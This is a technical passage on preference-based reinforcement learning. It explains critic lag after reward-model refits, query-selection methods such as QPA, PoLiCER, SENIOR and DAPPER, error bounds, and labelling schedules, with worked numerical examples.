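The on-policy version in these experiments also differed from PEBBLE in how it chose queries, and it normally had no exploration phase. When Lee and colleagues gave it the same exploration, it improved on two of the three walking and running tasks. In *B-Pref*, they gave both methods exploration and the same way of choosing queries, and PEBBLE still did better in most environments, especially on robot-arm tasks. However, the on-policy runs in both papers had an entropy bonus of zero, so they lacked the 2017 precaution against a changing reward. The *B-Pref* settings were tuned for each environment, so zero may have worked best.

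### Why relabelling doesn't fix the critic at once

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards immediately, but the critic's estimates change only through training. Leaving out SAC's entropy term, each training step moves the estimate $Q$ towards the reward for the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next one:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

A backup corrects the critic's value estimate by moving it toward the reward $r$ plus the critic's own discounted estimate of the next state's value. The reward comes from the relabelled buffer, but after the reward model is refitted, the critic's estimate for the next state still reflects the old rewards.

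Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 per step and the policy can repeat it forever. With a discount of 0.99, its value is $1+0.99+0.99^2+\cdots=100$. A refit then lowers the action's reward to 0, so its correct value is also 0. The first exact backup gives $0+0.99\times100=99$, and after $n$ backups the estimate is $100\times0.99^n$. It takes about 69 backups to reach 50 and about 230 to reach 10. If the stored rewards are not relabelled, every backup gives $1+0.99\times100=100$, and the estimate never falls.

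In the meantime, the policy follows the critic's ranking. If another behaviour earns a steady 0.5 per step, it is worth 50 and is the better choice as soon as the reward model is refit. But the critic ranks the worthless action higher until about the 69th backup, and until then training keeps pushing the policy towards that action.

In practice a backup takes many updates. PEBBLE's version of SAC takes the next-step estimate from a delayed copy of the critic, which moves only 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic always matched its target, the estimate in the example would need about 28,000 updates to halve. With one update per step and 20,000 steps between labelling sessions, the estimate would still be about 60 at the next refit.

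An endless loop with one reward is the worst case. A few backups are enough if the action leads within a few steps to states that the critic already values correctly. The delay also shrinks when each backup includes more real rewards. Ibarz and colleagues combined one-step and three-step returns. An exact three-step backup multiplies the error by $0.99^3$, or 0.970, so 23 backups halve the error. With five steps, the most that A2C used in the 2017 Atari runs, 14 backups are enough. A2C's critic goes out of date in the same way but can recover in fewer backups.

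### What later work changed

PEBBLE starts a new critic at the end of exploration. This critic has no old estimates to unlearn, but it must learn everything from a reward model fitted to the first few labels. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance dropped sharply at this point, most visibly when many labels were wrong. A bad reward model produces a bad critic, and training on that critic makes the policy lose what it gained by exploring.

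They solve this by also training the reward model during the exploration phase, to predict the exploration reward rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The critic is then consistent with the reward model when the first labels arrive, and the algorithm can keep both along with the policy. In tests on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, with 20,000 steps of exploration and 30% of the labels wrong, the drop was smaller and the recovery was faster. The critic still has to unlearn the exploration reward, but it can do so gradually as the labels change the reward model.

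*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a problem that could affect this solution. In its experiments, a reward model learned first from demonstrations, using squared error, and then from preference labels, using cross-entropy. When the loss changed at 400,000 steps, the gradients fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped learning. Cheng and colleagues also switch from squared error to cross-entropy, but their reward model evidently kept learning, perhaps because their first phase was far shorter and had a different target.

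*Residual Reward Models* instead keeps a prior reward fixed and trains only a correction to it, with the same loss throughout and no exploration phase. This may also help the critic, since part of the reward stays the same through every refit. However, the designers need a prior reward worth keeping.

Several methods change what the critic trains on. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) draws half of each batch from recent behaviour. *OHP-RL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, draws half of each batch from ordinary experience and half from steps where the robot carried out a preferred action and the algorithm also recorded a worse one. Its critic learns only from the actions the robot carried out. Another option is to reset the critic during training.

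*ACE* avoids the problem of scale by using direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a critic. DPO trains the policy on pairs of options, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change this loss. If a refit reversed which option is better, the policy would still have to unlearn the old preference.

### Choosing between the two families

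The choice between an on-policy algorithm and one with a replay buffer usually depends on how hard it is to collect experience. A physical robot collects experience in real time and wears out, so a replay buffer is worth maintaining to use each step many times. In a fast simulator, steps take little time, and an on-policy algorithm is simpler to run because it has no stored rewards to keep up to date. A replay buffer can shorten training, but it doesn't always do so. Ibarz and colleagues used one and still trained for 50 million steps, as many as in the 2017 Atari runs.

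When labels are the main constraint, the evidence also favours replay, at least for simulated robots. Lee and colleagues argue that on-policy training wastes labels because it learns slowly from each step, and PEBBLE's results with 1,400 labels support them. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a program answered the preference queries without mistakes. Hu and colleagues point out one advantage of on-policy training, which is that its queries always concern the policy's current behaviour, whereas queries drawn from a replay buffer can also show behaviour the policy has abandoned.

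On-policy training is the safer choice if the reward model changes often or by large amounts. It discards old rewards with each batch, so the critic can catch up sooner. With replay, one bad refit overwrites every reward in the buffer. The next refit can correct those rewards, but by then the critic has trained on them for thousands of updates and needs time to recover. Designers who use replay therefore have more reason to check a new reward model on held-out labels before relabeling the buffer.

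For language models, interaction means generating text, and the usual algorithms train on newly generated responses. Some developers also restart the policy from the same initial model each time they refit the reward model, so that the policy keeps nothing it learned from the old reward.

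## Choosing which behaviour to ask about

A policy produces far more behaviour between two labelling sessions than anyone can judge. Hu and colleagues asked for 10 labels after every 20,000 steps in tests with a simulated two-legged walker. Dividing 20,000 steps into 50-step clips gives 400 clips and 79,800 possible pairs, or about 8,000 pairs per label. The reward model will be most accurate around the pairs the selection routine chooses, and the policy then learns from that model.

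### Rules for picking pairs

Most selection routines follow one of these procedures or a mixture of them:

- Random choice: draw two segments at random from the stored trajectories and show them.
- Ensemble disagreement, the 2017 rule: draw more pairs than people will see and keep those on which the networks' predictions vary most.
- Recent behaviour: set aside everything except the last few trajectories and choose at random among those.
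- Policy likelihood: calculate how probable the current policy makes the actions in each stored segment, and favour the segments with the highest probability.

The disagreement rule is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose three networks each predict the chance that a person will prefer the first clip of a pair:

| Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
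| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first row, the networks all predict about 0.5, as they might for two nearly identical falls. The answer would be close to random, so the rule doesn't select this pair. The second pair has the same average prediction, but at least one network must be badly wrong about it, and the answer will help correct that network. Uncertainty sampling, a simpler rule that selects pairs with average predictions near 0.5, doesn't distinguish between the two.

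In practice the advantage over random choice has been small. When Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their 2017 design separately, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. They wanted to choose queries by the expected value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the result, and called disagreement a crude approximation to it. Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 and Lee and colleagues in 2021 also found that elaborate rules often beat random choice only slightly. *OPRIDE* (2026) criticises disagreement as an inefficient way to find the best policy when all the queries come from a fixed dataset. Disagreement is still used, however. Google DeepMind, for example, chose queries by variance for a language model in 2026.

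One weakness is that variance measures only the reward model's uncertainty about an answer. The networks can make opposite predictions for a pair of clips that has no bearing on what the policy does next.

### Queries about abandoned behaviour

Hu and colleagues think the elaborate rules for choosing queries do less well than expected mainly because they select segments outside the current policy's visitation distribution. The answers then improve the reward model in states the policy no longer visits, a problem they call query-policy misalignment.

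Suppose Hopper flailed on its back for a while early in training, and people labelled few of those clips. By the tenth session it is attempting flips, but the flailing clips are still stored and the networks still disagree about them. A disagreement rule may therefore use several of the session's queries on flailing. The answers improve the reward model overall, but they don't help the policy choose between two kinds of flip.

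Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with a small navigation task. A point had to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving at most 1 along each axis per step, so the best route was a diagonal of nine steps. A program answered the queries using the negative distance to the goal as the true reward. They ran PEBBLE with a budget of eight labels, one per session, on segments of five steps. The first query was random in every run. After that, one version continued at random, another used disagreement, and a third chose among the newest segments.

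The random and disagreement rules mostly picked segments from places the current policy didn't visit. The version that asked about new segments learned much better. Its reward model also differed usefully from the true reward, penalising detours more strictly than the distance to the goal does.

Eight labels on a toy problem are weak evidence, so they also tested three tasks with simulated walking and running robots. At each querying session, they calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for ordinary PEBBLE, but when they restricted its queries to recent behaviour, the likelihood rose considerably, and so did the policy's returns.

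This explanation fits methods with a replay buffer, but not the 2017 result. The 2017 experiments used on-policy algorithms, whose queries come from current behaviour anyway, and choosing queries by disagreement still did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Another possible cause is that the pairs with the highest variance resemble one another, so the annotator answers nearly the same question many times in a session. Some selection methods cluster the candidates first to avoid this.

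### QPA

Hu and colleagues' own method, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes PEBBLE in about 20 lines of code. It works as follows:

1. Keep a small extra buffer with only the most recent trajectories, usually ten.
2. At each session, choose pairs of segments at random from this buffer and collect the labels.
3. Fit one reward model, not an ensemble, to all the labels so far. For each label, cut 20 pairs of shorter snippets out of the two clips and give every pair the same answer.
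4. Relabel the replay buffer.
5. Train the critic on batches drawn half from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent trajectories.

After the last label, the critic goes back to ordinary batches from the whole buffer.

The change in step 1 makes the candidates for queries much more recent. In these tests, PEBBLE drew its queries from the last 100 trajectories. On the walking tasks, a trajectory lasts 1,000 steps and there was a session every 20,000 steps, so the candidates went back five sessions. The last ten trajectories cover only 10,000 steps, all produced since the last update of the reward model.

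Step 3 gets more training examples from each label, but the label may not fit all of them. The clips have 50 steps and the snippets 35 to 45. If a person preferred a clip of Hopper because of a clean landing in its last few steps, some snippets will be labelled as preferred even though they leave out the landing.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a method in which the reward model also labels extra pairs by itself when its prediction is confident. A program gave the labels. The table shows some of the average scores at the end of training, with success rates for the robot arm that opens a door:

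| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand, 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Door-open, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 combinations of task and label budget. The difference in any one combination is less certain, since each average comes from five runs that varied a lot. On Quadruped-walk, the standard deviation was about 300 for both PEBBLE and QPA, much more than the difference between their averages.

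Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Asking about recent behaviour improved the results on its own, but the full gain also required the mixed batches. The mixed batches alone helped slightly on some tasks. The snippets usually helped.

The recent buffer can also be too small. With very few trajectories, the two clips in a pair tend to look alike, so the reward model learns less from the comparison. A buffer of 50 trajectories was too large on Quadruped-run, where QPA lost its improvement. Ten was a good compromise for walking and running, but Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 for the robot arm.

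QPA also learned faster than PEBBLE on Cheetah-run when trained on 100 labels from two people. Their labels sometimes differed from those of the labelling program, which counted only forward speed and so ranked a robot that slid forward while lying down above one that stood still. The robot moved more naturally under the policy trained on people's labels.

Tests in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) were less favourable to QPA. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, QPA and PEBBLE both averaged a 53% success rate. QPA did better on three tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. When unlocking a door, QPA succeeded 28% of the time and PEBBLE 52%, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported 80% for QPA and 74% for PEBBLE. The two groups used different settings, and each figure in *SENIOR* comes from only 50 test episodes, so neither result is secure. The evidence for asking about recent behaviour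 is stronger for walking and running robots than for robot arms.

### What the error bound covers

Hu and colleagues support QPA with a short theoretical argument. Let $d^\pi$ be the current policy's visitation distribution. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error, the mean of $|\hat r-r|$ over $d^\pi$. And let $\alpha$ be the critic's average error over $d^\pi$ in estimating the policy's future predicted reward. The average gap between the critic's estimates $\hat Q$ and the policy's true values $Q_r$ then has an upper limit:

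$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big|Q_r-\hat Q\big|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0$, the limit is 1, which is small compared with the value of 100 from a steady reward of 1 per step. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues explain that QPA's recent queries are meant to keep $\epsilon$ small and its mixed batches are meant to keep $\alpha$ small. Errors in places the policy never visits don't affect the limit.

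The proof follows the error from one step to the next. Let $e(s,a)$ be the gap between the policy's value under the true reward and its value under the predicted reward. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step, so

$$e(s,a)\;\le\;|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\big]$$

The average of the first term over $d^\pi$ is at most $\epsilon$. Hu and colleagues then treat the average of $e$ as the same at the next step as at the current one. If $E$ is that average, then $E\le\epsilon+\gamma E$, so $E\le\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the critic's own error gives the result.

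The two averages are equal only if $d^\pi$ is stationary, meaning that one more step of the policy leaves it unchanged. A plain average over a 1,000-step walking episode is close to stationary, because moving every visit forward by one step replaces only one visit in a thousand. Theoretical work often uses a discounted distribution instead, which weights a visit at step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$, and the bound can then fail. If the reward model is wrong only at step 500 of an episode that never returns to the same state, the average value error is about $500\epsilon$, which exceeds the bound of $100\epsilon$.

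Preference labels also can't guarantee a small $\epsilon$, because they don't determine the reward's zero point. A reward model that is 0.5 too high at every step has $\epsilon=0.5$ and a limit of 50, even if it ranks all clips of equal length correctly.

More importantly for a running loop, the limit calculated for one policy may not hold after the policy changes. If an update takes the policy into new behaviour for 5% of its time, and the reward model's average error there is 0.5, then $\epsilon$ rises from 0.01 to about 0.035, and the limit from 1 to about 3.5. The policy can also adopt the new behaviour because the reward model scores it too highly. Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuitive explanation and don't claim that it is tight. It explains why accuracy around the current policy is useful, but it doesn't show that this accuracy is enough for the policy to improve. Improvement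 also requires comparing the policy's usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and those rare actions have little weight in either average.

### Likelihood instead of age

The age of a clip is only a rough guide to whether it shows current behaviour. An old clip may show what the policy still does, and a large update can make recent clips irrelevant. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method, PoLiCER, that selects queries by their likelihood under the current policy.

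The usual measure of a segment's likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the policy gives each action in a 50-step segment a probability of 0.8, the log-probabilities sum to −11.2. If it gives each action a probability of 0.4, the sum is −45.8, and the segment is a much worse candidate. Robots have continuous actions, so the calculation uses probability densities, but the comparison works the same way.

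This measure has its own weakness. It depends on what the policy would do in the recorded situations, but not on whether the policy still reaches them. A clip of Hopper getting up from the floor can score well even if Hopper no longer falls, because the policy would still make it get up in the same way.

PoLiCER's other part addresses a side effect of policy-aligned queries. Heo and colleagues found that using only these queries gives overly local guidance and leads to overestimation, because the model overfits to the early feedback. The problem can reinforce itself. The first labels cover a narrow range of behaviour, and the reward model may score part of that range too highly. The critic adds these scores up into large estimates, and the policy moves towards the overrated behaviour. The next queries then come from the same narrow range.

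PoLiCER addresses this by using the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and its critic. Resetting on a fixed schedule would discard what the networks had learned even when nothing was wrong. Resetting the two networks together also makes sense, because the critic would otherwise keep its inflated estimates. The drawback is that both have to learn again from the stored labels and experience.

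Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. They agree with Hu and colleagues that outdated queries waste labels, but found that up-to-date queries are not enough on their own.

### Pairs that people can judge

The rules so far select queries based on how an answer would help the reward model or the policy, without accounting for whether a person can answer. Two recent clips of the same policy can be so alike that the person has to guess, and the resulting label will be wrong about half the time.

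*SENIOR* looks for pairs with visible, different movement. For each candidate pair, the program estimates how tightly the positions of the robot's gripper cluster within each clip. A gripper that hardly moves gives a dense cluster, so the program keeps the pairs with the lowest density. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and measures how similar the two directions are,

$$d=\mathbf v^0\cdot\mathbf v^1,$$

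where $\mathbf v^0$ and $\mathbf v^1$ are arrows of length 1. Pairs with a low $d$ go to the person. The arrows come from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions spread out most but doesn't fix which end of the line is the front. Taken literally, the formula could therefore give −1, the score for opposite movements, to two clips that move the same way.

Adding *SENIOR* to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on the six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%. Ni and colleagues also gave the policy an exploration bonus, so the selection rule doesn't account for the whole gain. A program answered the queries in simulation and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the gain there can't come from easier judgements. Clips with more movement probably helped because they contain more information about the task. The benefit may be larger with human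 labellers, but testing that would require an experiment with them.

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, try to learn what people can judge. Working with four-legged robots, they argue that a single policy produces too little variety because each version is a small modification of the last. *DAPPER* therefore trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and keeps the old ones. Each query shows one run of the newest policy and one run of an earlier one.

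The person can also answer that there is no telling which run is better. *DAPPER* trains a second network on these answers, the discriminator, to predict whether a person will be able to judge a pair. The discriminator's predictions have two uses. They make judgeable pairs more likely to be chosen, and they form part of the policy's reward:

$$r=(1-\beta)\,R^H+\beta\,R^D$$

$R^H$ is the reward model's score, and $R^D$ is a prediction of how easy it is to tell the policy apart from earlier ones. With $\beta=0.6$, $R^D$ has the larger weight. The policy therefore learns partly to differ from earlier policies in ways that people can rank, which is more useful for finding good queries than for producing the final behaviour.

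Kadokawa and colleagues report that *DAPPER* needed fewer queries than earlier methods and was the only one to learn consistently when the preferences were hard to judge. They also ran the learned policies on a real robot. However, the method needs a lot of simulation. Each new policy trains for 300 rounds of 128 episodes with 128 steps each, or about 4.9 million steps, and yields only ten queries, whereas PEBBLE got 140 labels from every 20,000 steps. Using more computation to save human time makes sense in a fast simulator, but a physical robot could not practise that much between sessions.

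### Behaviour the policy does not yet show

If people see only what the policy does now, they can't express a preference for something better that it hasn't tried. Suppose Hopper has learned to roll backwards along the ground, so every recent clip shows a roll. The labels can show which roll people like best, but they give the reward model no evidence that people would much prefer a jump.

Hu and colleagues tested one answer to this objection by drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer. Performance fell on the walking and running tasks. They concluded that searching more widely for good behaviour wastes labels, because it finds good segments only by chance. But a replay buffer contains only what the policy has already done, and most of that is worse than its current behaviour. The test is therefore good evidence against asking about past behaviour, but provides little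 evidence about whether to ask about behaviour the policy has never produced.

Their other reply is more convincing. They distinguish exploration by the policy from exploration by the selection rule, and leave the first to SAC's built-in reward for varied actions. When they removed that reward, QPA performed worse. On this view, the policy finds a new behaviour by chance, a clip of it enters the recent buffer, and people judge it at the next session. This works as long as small random variations are enough to reach the better behaviour. Such variations might turn a low hop into a higher one, but are unlikely to turn a roll into a jump.

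Several methods do more to help the policy explore. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies with separate replay buffers. One, the anchor, maximises the predicted reward, while the others are trained to behave differently. *PB²* pairs clips at random from every member's recent trajectories, so the clips are up to date and show more than one way of behaving. *SENIOR* adds an exploration bonus for gripper positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the policy's own experience. The bonus shrinks over time.

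Another approach uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide what the policy should try. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri and Jain (2025) keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions and over how the environment works. Their algorithm is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling. In its basic form, that method draws one possibility at random and finds the best option under it, keeps drawing until a different option comes out best, and then compares these two serious candidates. Agnihotri and Jain prove limits on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, and their practical version beat existing methods in simulations and in image generation.

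For language models, researchers have mostly turned to optimism. VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization), which Cen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of three similar methods from that year. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, summarise their shared objective roughly as

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_r\Big\{-\text{loss}(r)+\lambda\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\}$$

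The loss measures how badly a reward function fits the labels. $J(r,\pi)$ is the reward policy $\pi$ would receive under $r$, minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, the second term favours the one under which the best policy achieves the highest $J$.

Suppose one reward function has a loss of 100 and a best achievable value of 5, and another has a loss of 100.3 and a best value of 6, because it gives a high score to a kind of response that nobody has labelled. With $\lambda=0.5$, the totals ($\lambda$ times the best value, minus the loss) are −97.5 and −97.3, so the second function is chosen. The policy trains on it and starts to produce that kind of response, and people then label some examples. If they dislike them, the function no longer fits the labels and its total falls below the first function's. If they like them,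 the policy has found something that random variation might have missed. The designers must also fix the reward's zero point, or adding a constant to every score would raise the best value without affecting the loss.

Another obstacle, which optimism doesn't remove, depends on what each new response is compared with. Chen and colleagues show that the known guarantees for all the earlier methods, optimistic or not, require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that is far better than the other wins almost every time, so the labels give almost no information about how much better it is.

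Suppose response A is 8 points better than a weak response and response B is 9 points better. A loses to the weak response about once in 3,000 comparisons, and B about once in 8,100. Telling A and B apart by comparing each with the weak response would take thousands of labels, and each additional point by which both beat it multiplies that number by about 2.7. If people compare B with A directly, they prefer B 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to show that B is better.

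Some developers pair a response from the current policy with one from the original model. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice because, once the policy has improved, its response nearly always wins even if it is far from the best. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, takes the second response from an earlier version of the policy and periodically replaces that version. It also changes the optimistic term to favour a high predicted chance of beating that earlier version instead of a high reward. With these changes, the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with the reward range. In experiments with language models, SE-POPO did better than other methods, both with and without deliberate exploration.

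The same arithmetic applies to clips of robots. It favours QPA, which compares recent clips with each other, because these are usually of similar quality. *DAPPER* is more likely to select pairs that add little information, because it can match a run of the newest policy with a run of a much worse early one. Such a pair is very easy to judge, but if the reward model already gives the new run a 99% chance of winning, the answer carries on average only 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even match. The easiest pairs to judge are often the least informative, so a rule that selects for clear answers also needs some measure of whether the reward model could have predicted them.

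## Timing the three processes

A label is most useful while the policy still behaves as it did in the labeled clips and still has training left. Designers control this timing through three rates: how many labels people give per step of experience, how much the reward model trains on each label, and how many updates the policy makes before its reward changes.

### The first labels

At the start of a run, the reward model's weights are random, so its scores are unrelated to people's preferences. A policy trained on these scores could settle on whatever behaviour happens to score highest, and it might have stopped exploring other behaviours by the time labels correct the scores.

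Christiano and colleagues collected some labels before policy training began, using clips of a policy with random weights. On the robot tasks, they collected 25% of the comparisons this way, or 175 of 700. On Atari, they collected 500 of 5,500, then trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs (full passes through the labels) to make the policy less likely to irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

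Two hundred passes over 500 labels give the reward model 100,000 training examples. Once the run was under way, it processed about one label for every 10 policy steps, so processing 100,000 would have taken a million steps. The policy was updated once every 80 steps, so in that time it would have made 12,500 updates on a reward that was still close to random.

The open-source library `imitation` implements the 2017 algorithm with similar defaults. It collects 10% of the labels before policy training starts and fits the reward model to them for 200 times the usual number of epochs, according to its *Preference Comparisons* documentation.

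With human labellers, this first stage can take up most of a short run. Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced the 2017 paper as a side project, trained a policy to stay alongside other cars in Enduro. The run took about two and a half hours. He spent the first hour labelling 500 pairs of clips from a random policy, and pretraining the reward model took another half hour. He trained the policy in the last hour, while he continued to label. When he reused saved labels, a whole run took half an hour.

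A larger first batch gives the policy a better reward to start from, but it uses more labels on behaviour that the policy will soon stop producing. Christiano and colleagues report runs with only one other starting share, in which they collected every label at the start and got much worse results. An exploration phase like PEBBLE's makes the first batch more informative.

### The declining schedule

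After the first batch, Christiano and colleagues asked for labels at a rate that fell as training went on. For Atari the rate after $T$ steps was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\text{M}}{T+5\text{M}}$$

where M stands for a million. The rate halves by step 5 million and falls to one eleventh of its starting value by step 50 million, the end of the run. Adding up the rate from the start gives the number of labels collected by step $T$. With 5,000 labels left after the first batch, this is

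$$N(T)=5{,}000\times\frac{\ln(1+T/5\text{M})}{\ln 11}$$

The table shows the resulting timetable.

| Steps (millions) | Labels | Steps per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,445 | 3,460 |
| 5–10 | 845 | 5,910 |
| 10–15 | 600 | 8,330 |
| 15–25 | 845 | 11,830 |
| 25–45 | 1,065 | 18,780 |
| 45–50 | 199 | 25,160 |

The first tenth of training gets about 1,445 labels and the last tenth about 200. Half of the 5,000 labels arrive by step 11.6 million.

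These figures assume that $T$ and the length of the run are in the same unit. But Christiano and colleagues give $T$ in frames and the run in timesteps, and their policy acted only once every four frames. If $T$ counts single frames, the run lasts 200 million frames, and the first tenth gets about 2,170 labels and the last about 140. They also lowered the labelling rate in steps, every 5 million frames, while the formula treats the decline as smooth.

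The schedule balances early labels against late ones. An early label improves the reward for nearly all of the policy's training, whereas one that arrives at step 45 million can influence only the last 5 million steps. But the late label can cover behaviour that did not exist earlier. The declining label rate becomes a problem when the policy discovers something new near the end. At one label per 25,000 steps, the next ten labels take 250,000 steps to arrive, during which the policy makes about 3,100 updates. Some of those labels may not cover the new behaviour.

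Lee and colleagues compared three query schedules in *B-Pref*, running PEBBLE ten times per setting with a separate program that answered queries without mistakes. One schedule kept the number of queries per session constant, another started at twice that number and decreased, and the third started at half that number and increased. In most environments, neither changing schedule gave a big gain over the constant one. Rahtz also asked for labels at a constant rate, and his policies still learned Pong from a program's labels and the Enduro task from his own.

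This evidence suggests that the exact shape of the schedule rarely matters much, but it doesn't cover a decline as steep as the one used for Atari in 2017, which gives the first tenth of the run 2.9 times what an even schedule would. Doubling the first session is milder than that, and Rahtz ran no comparison with a declining rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work study schedules that adapt during training rather than fixed rules.

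Software can also use the same name for quite different schedules. The default in the imitation library is called "hyperbolic" and has the same general shape as the 2017 formula, but it is defined as $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the whole of training, so the rate only halves. In an imitation tutorial with 200 labels, the program prints the timetable 20, 51, 41, 34, 29, 25, where the 20 are the initial labels. The Atari schedule corresponds to $1/(1+10t)$, which would change the last five numbers to about 108, 31, 18, 13 and 10. Users can also supply their own function.

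### How much to train between labels

The Atari reward model trained on its latest 3,000 labels in a repeating loop, processing one label every 10 steps, so each loop took 30,000 steps. It processed about 350 stored labels for every new one early in the run and about 2,500 by the last tenth, when roughly one new label arrived per loop. With more training per label, the model learns more from each answer but risks memorising it.

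Labels collected late also have far fewer training passes in which to correct the reward model. A label that arrives at step 10 million can get more than 1,300 passes before the run ends, while one that arrives at step 49 million gets about 33.

The reward model processed about eight labels for every policy update. Christiano and colleagues did not set this ratio directly. They describe one label per 10 steps as what typically happened on their hardware, since the two programs ran independently. A faster machine for the reward model or a slower game simulator would have changed the ratio. These rates are therefore worth measuring again when an asynchronous system moves to new computers, even if the code's settings stay the same.

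### Sessions at fixed intervals

In *B-Pref*, by contrast, designers choose the rates explicitly. After an exploration phase, the loop works as follows:

1. Every $K$ steps, stop the policy, choose $M$ queries and collect the answers.
2. Add the answers to the stored labels and fit the reward model.
3. Let the policy act and train for another $K$ steps on the new reward, then return to the first step.

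PEBBLE's settings show how far the numbers vary between tasks:

| Task | $K$ | $M$ | Total labels | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 20,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 10 |
| Four-legged robot | 30,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 10 |
| Robot arm | 5,000 | 50 or 100 | 10,000 or 20,000 | 200 |

A larger budget made each session bigger without adding sessions. On the walker, the labels ran out within about 200,000 steps, and the reward model stopped changing after that.

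The ratio $M/K$ sets the number of labels per step, but designers still have to choose the size of a session. On the walker, 10 queries every 2,000 steps would produce labels at the same rate as 100 every 20,000. The smaller sessions would keep the queries closer to the policy's current behaviour. They would also change the reward ten times as often, with relabelling each time, and give the critic less time to adjust between changes.

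Large sessions also make near-duplicate queries more likely, because no answer can influence the other queries in the same session. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose a session's queries together using optimal experimental design, a statistical method for selecting the set of measurements that reveals as much as possible about unknown quantities. They prove guarantees for the policy's total shortfall during learning and for the quality of the final policy.

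Pausing policy training to collect labels causes no delay when a program gives them instantly, as in *B-Pref*. The imitation library also alternates between labelling and training, and its documentation lists a program as the only built-in source of labels. When people give the labels, the delay depends on the task. At four seconds per answer, one person can answer 100 queries in under seven minutes, so ten such sessions on the walker would pause training for just over an hour. The robot arm's 20,000 labels would take 22 hours, split into 200 sessions that someone would have to be present for.

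### Three programs joined by queues

Running the processes asynchronously avoids these stops, but they must then pass data to one another without waiting. Rahtz's version runs them as three separate programs, and each connection between them works differently.

Clips are easy to generate, so losing some does no harm. The policy program puts a clip in the queue only if the queue is empty. Otherwise it discards the clip and continues training. Between queries, the labelling program spends half a second collecting whatever clips it can and adds them to its own store, from which it picks the next pair.

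Labels take human effort to collect, so the programs never discard one. If the queue is full, the labelling program waits for room before adding a label. A background thread constantly moves labels from the queue into the reward program's database, even while the reward model is training.

The reward model's parameters must also reach the policy program. Both programs keep a copy of the reward model, and the software automatically copies each update from the reward program to the policy program.

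This arrangement prevents a slow labeller from blocking the policy, but people may still not label at the planned rate. Christiano and colleagues' contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and on Atari they could start half an hour early or late. An Atari run of 50 million steps took about a day, so the policy could take about a million steps without new labels during a half-hour delay.

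The declining schedule makes this harder for people to follow. At that speed, it requires about one answer every four seconds at the start, close to a contractor's full working pace, but only one every 46 seconds at the end. Someone working at full pace for the final hour would give 900 labels instead of about 80, all on behaviour from that hour. Christiano and colleagues list such concentration of labels, human error and disagreement between contractors as possible reasons why Atari agents trained on human labels often did no better than agents trained on 40% fewer labels from a program. Their experiments don't separate the three.

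The opposite problem occurs when labellers work faster than clips arrive. The 2017 contractors sometimes saw an error message when this happened, and were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page. A labelling program with its own store of clips, like Rahtz's, can keep showing pairs during a shortage. But if it picks from that store at random, some of the pairs will show behaviour the policy no longer produces.

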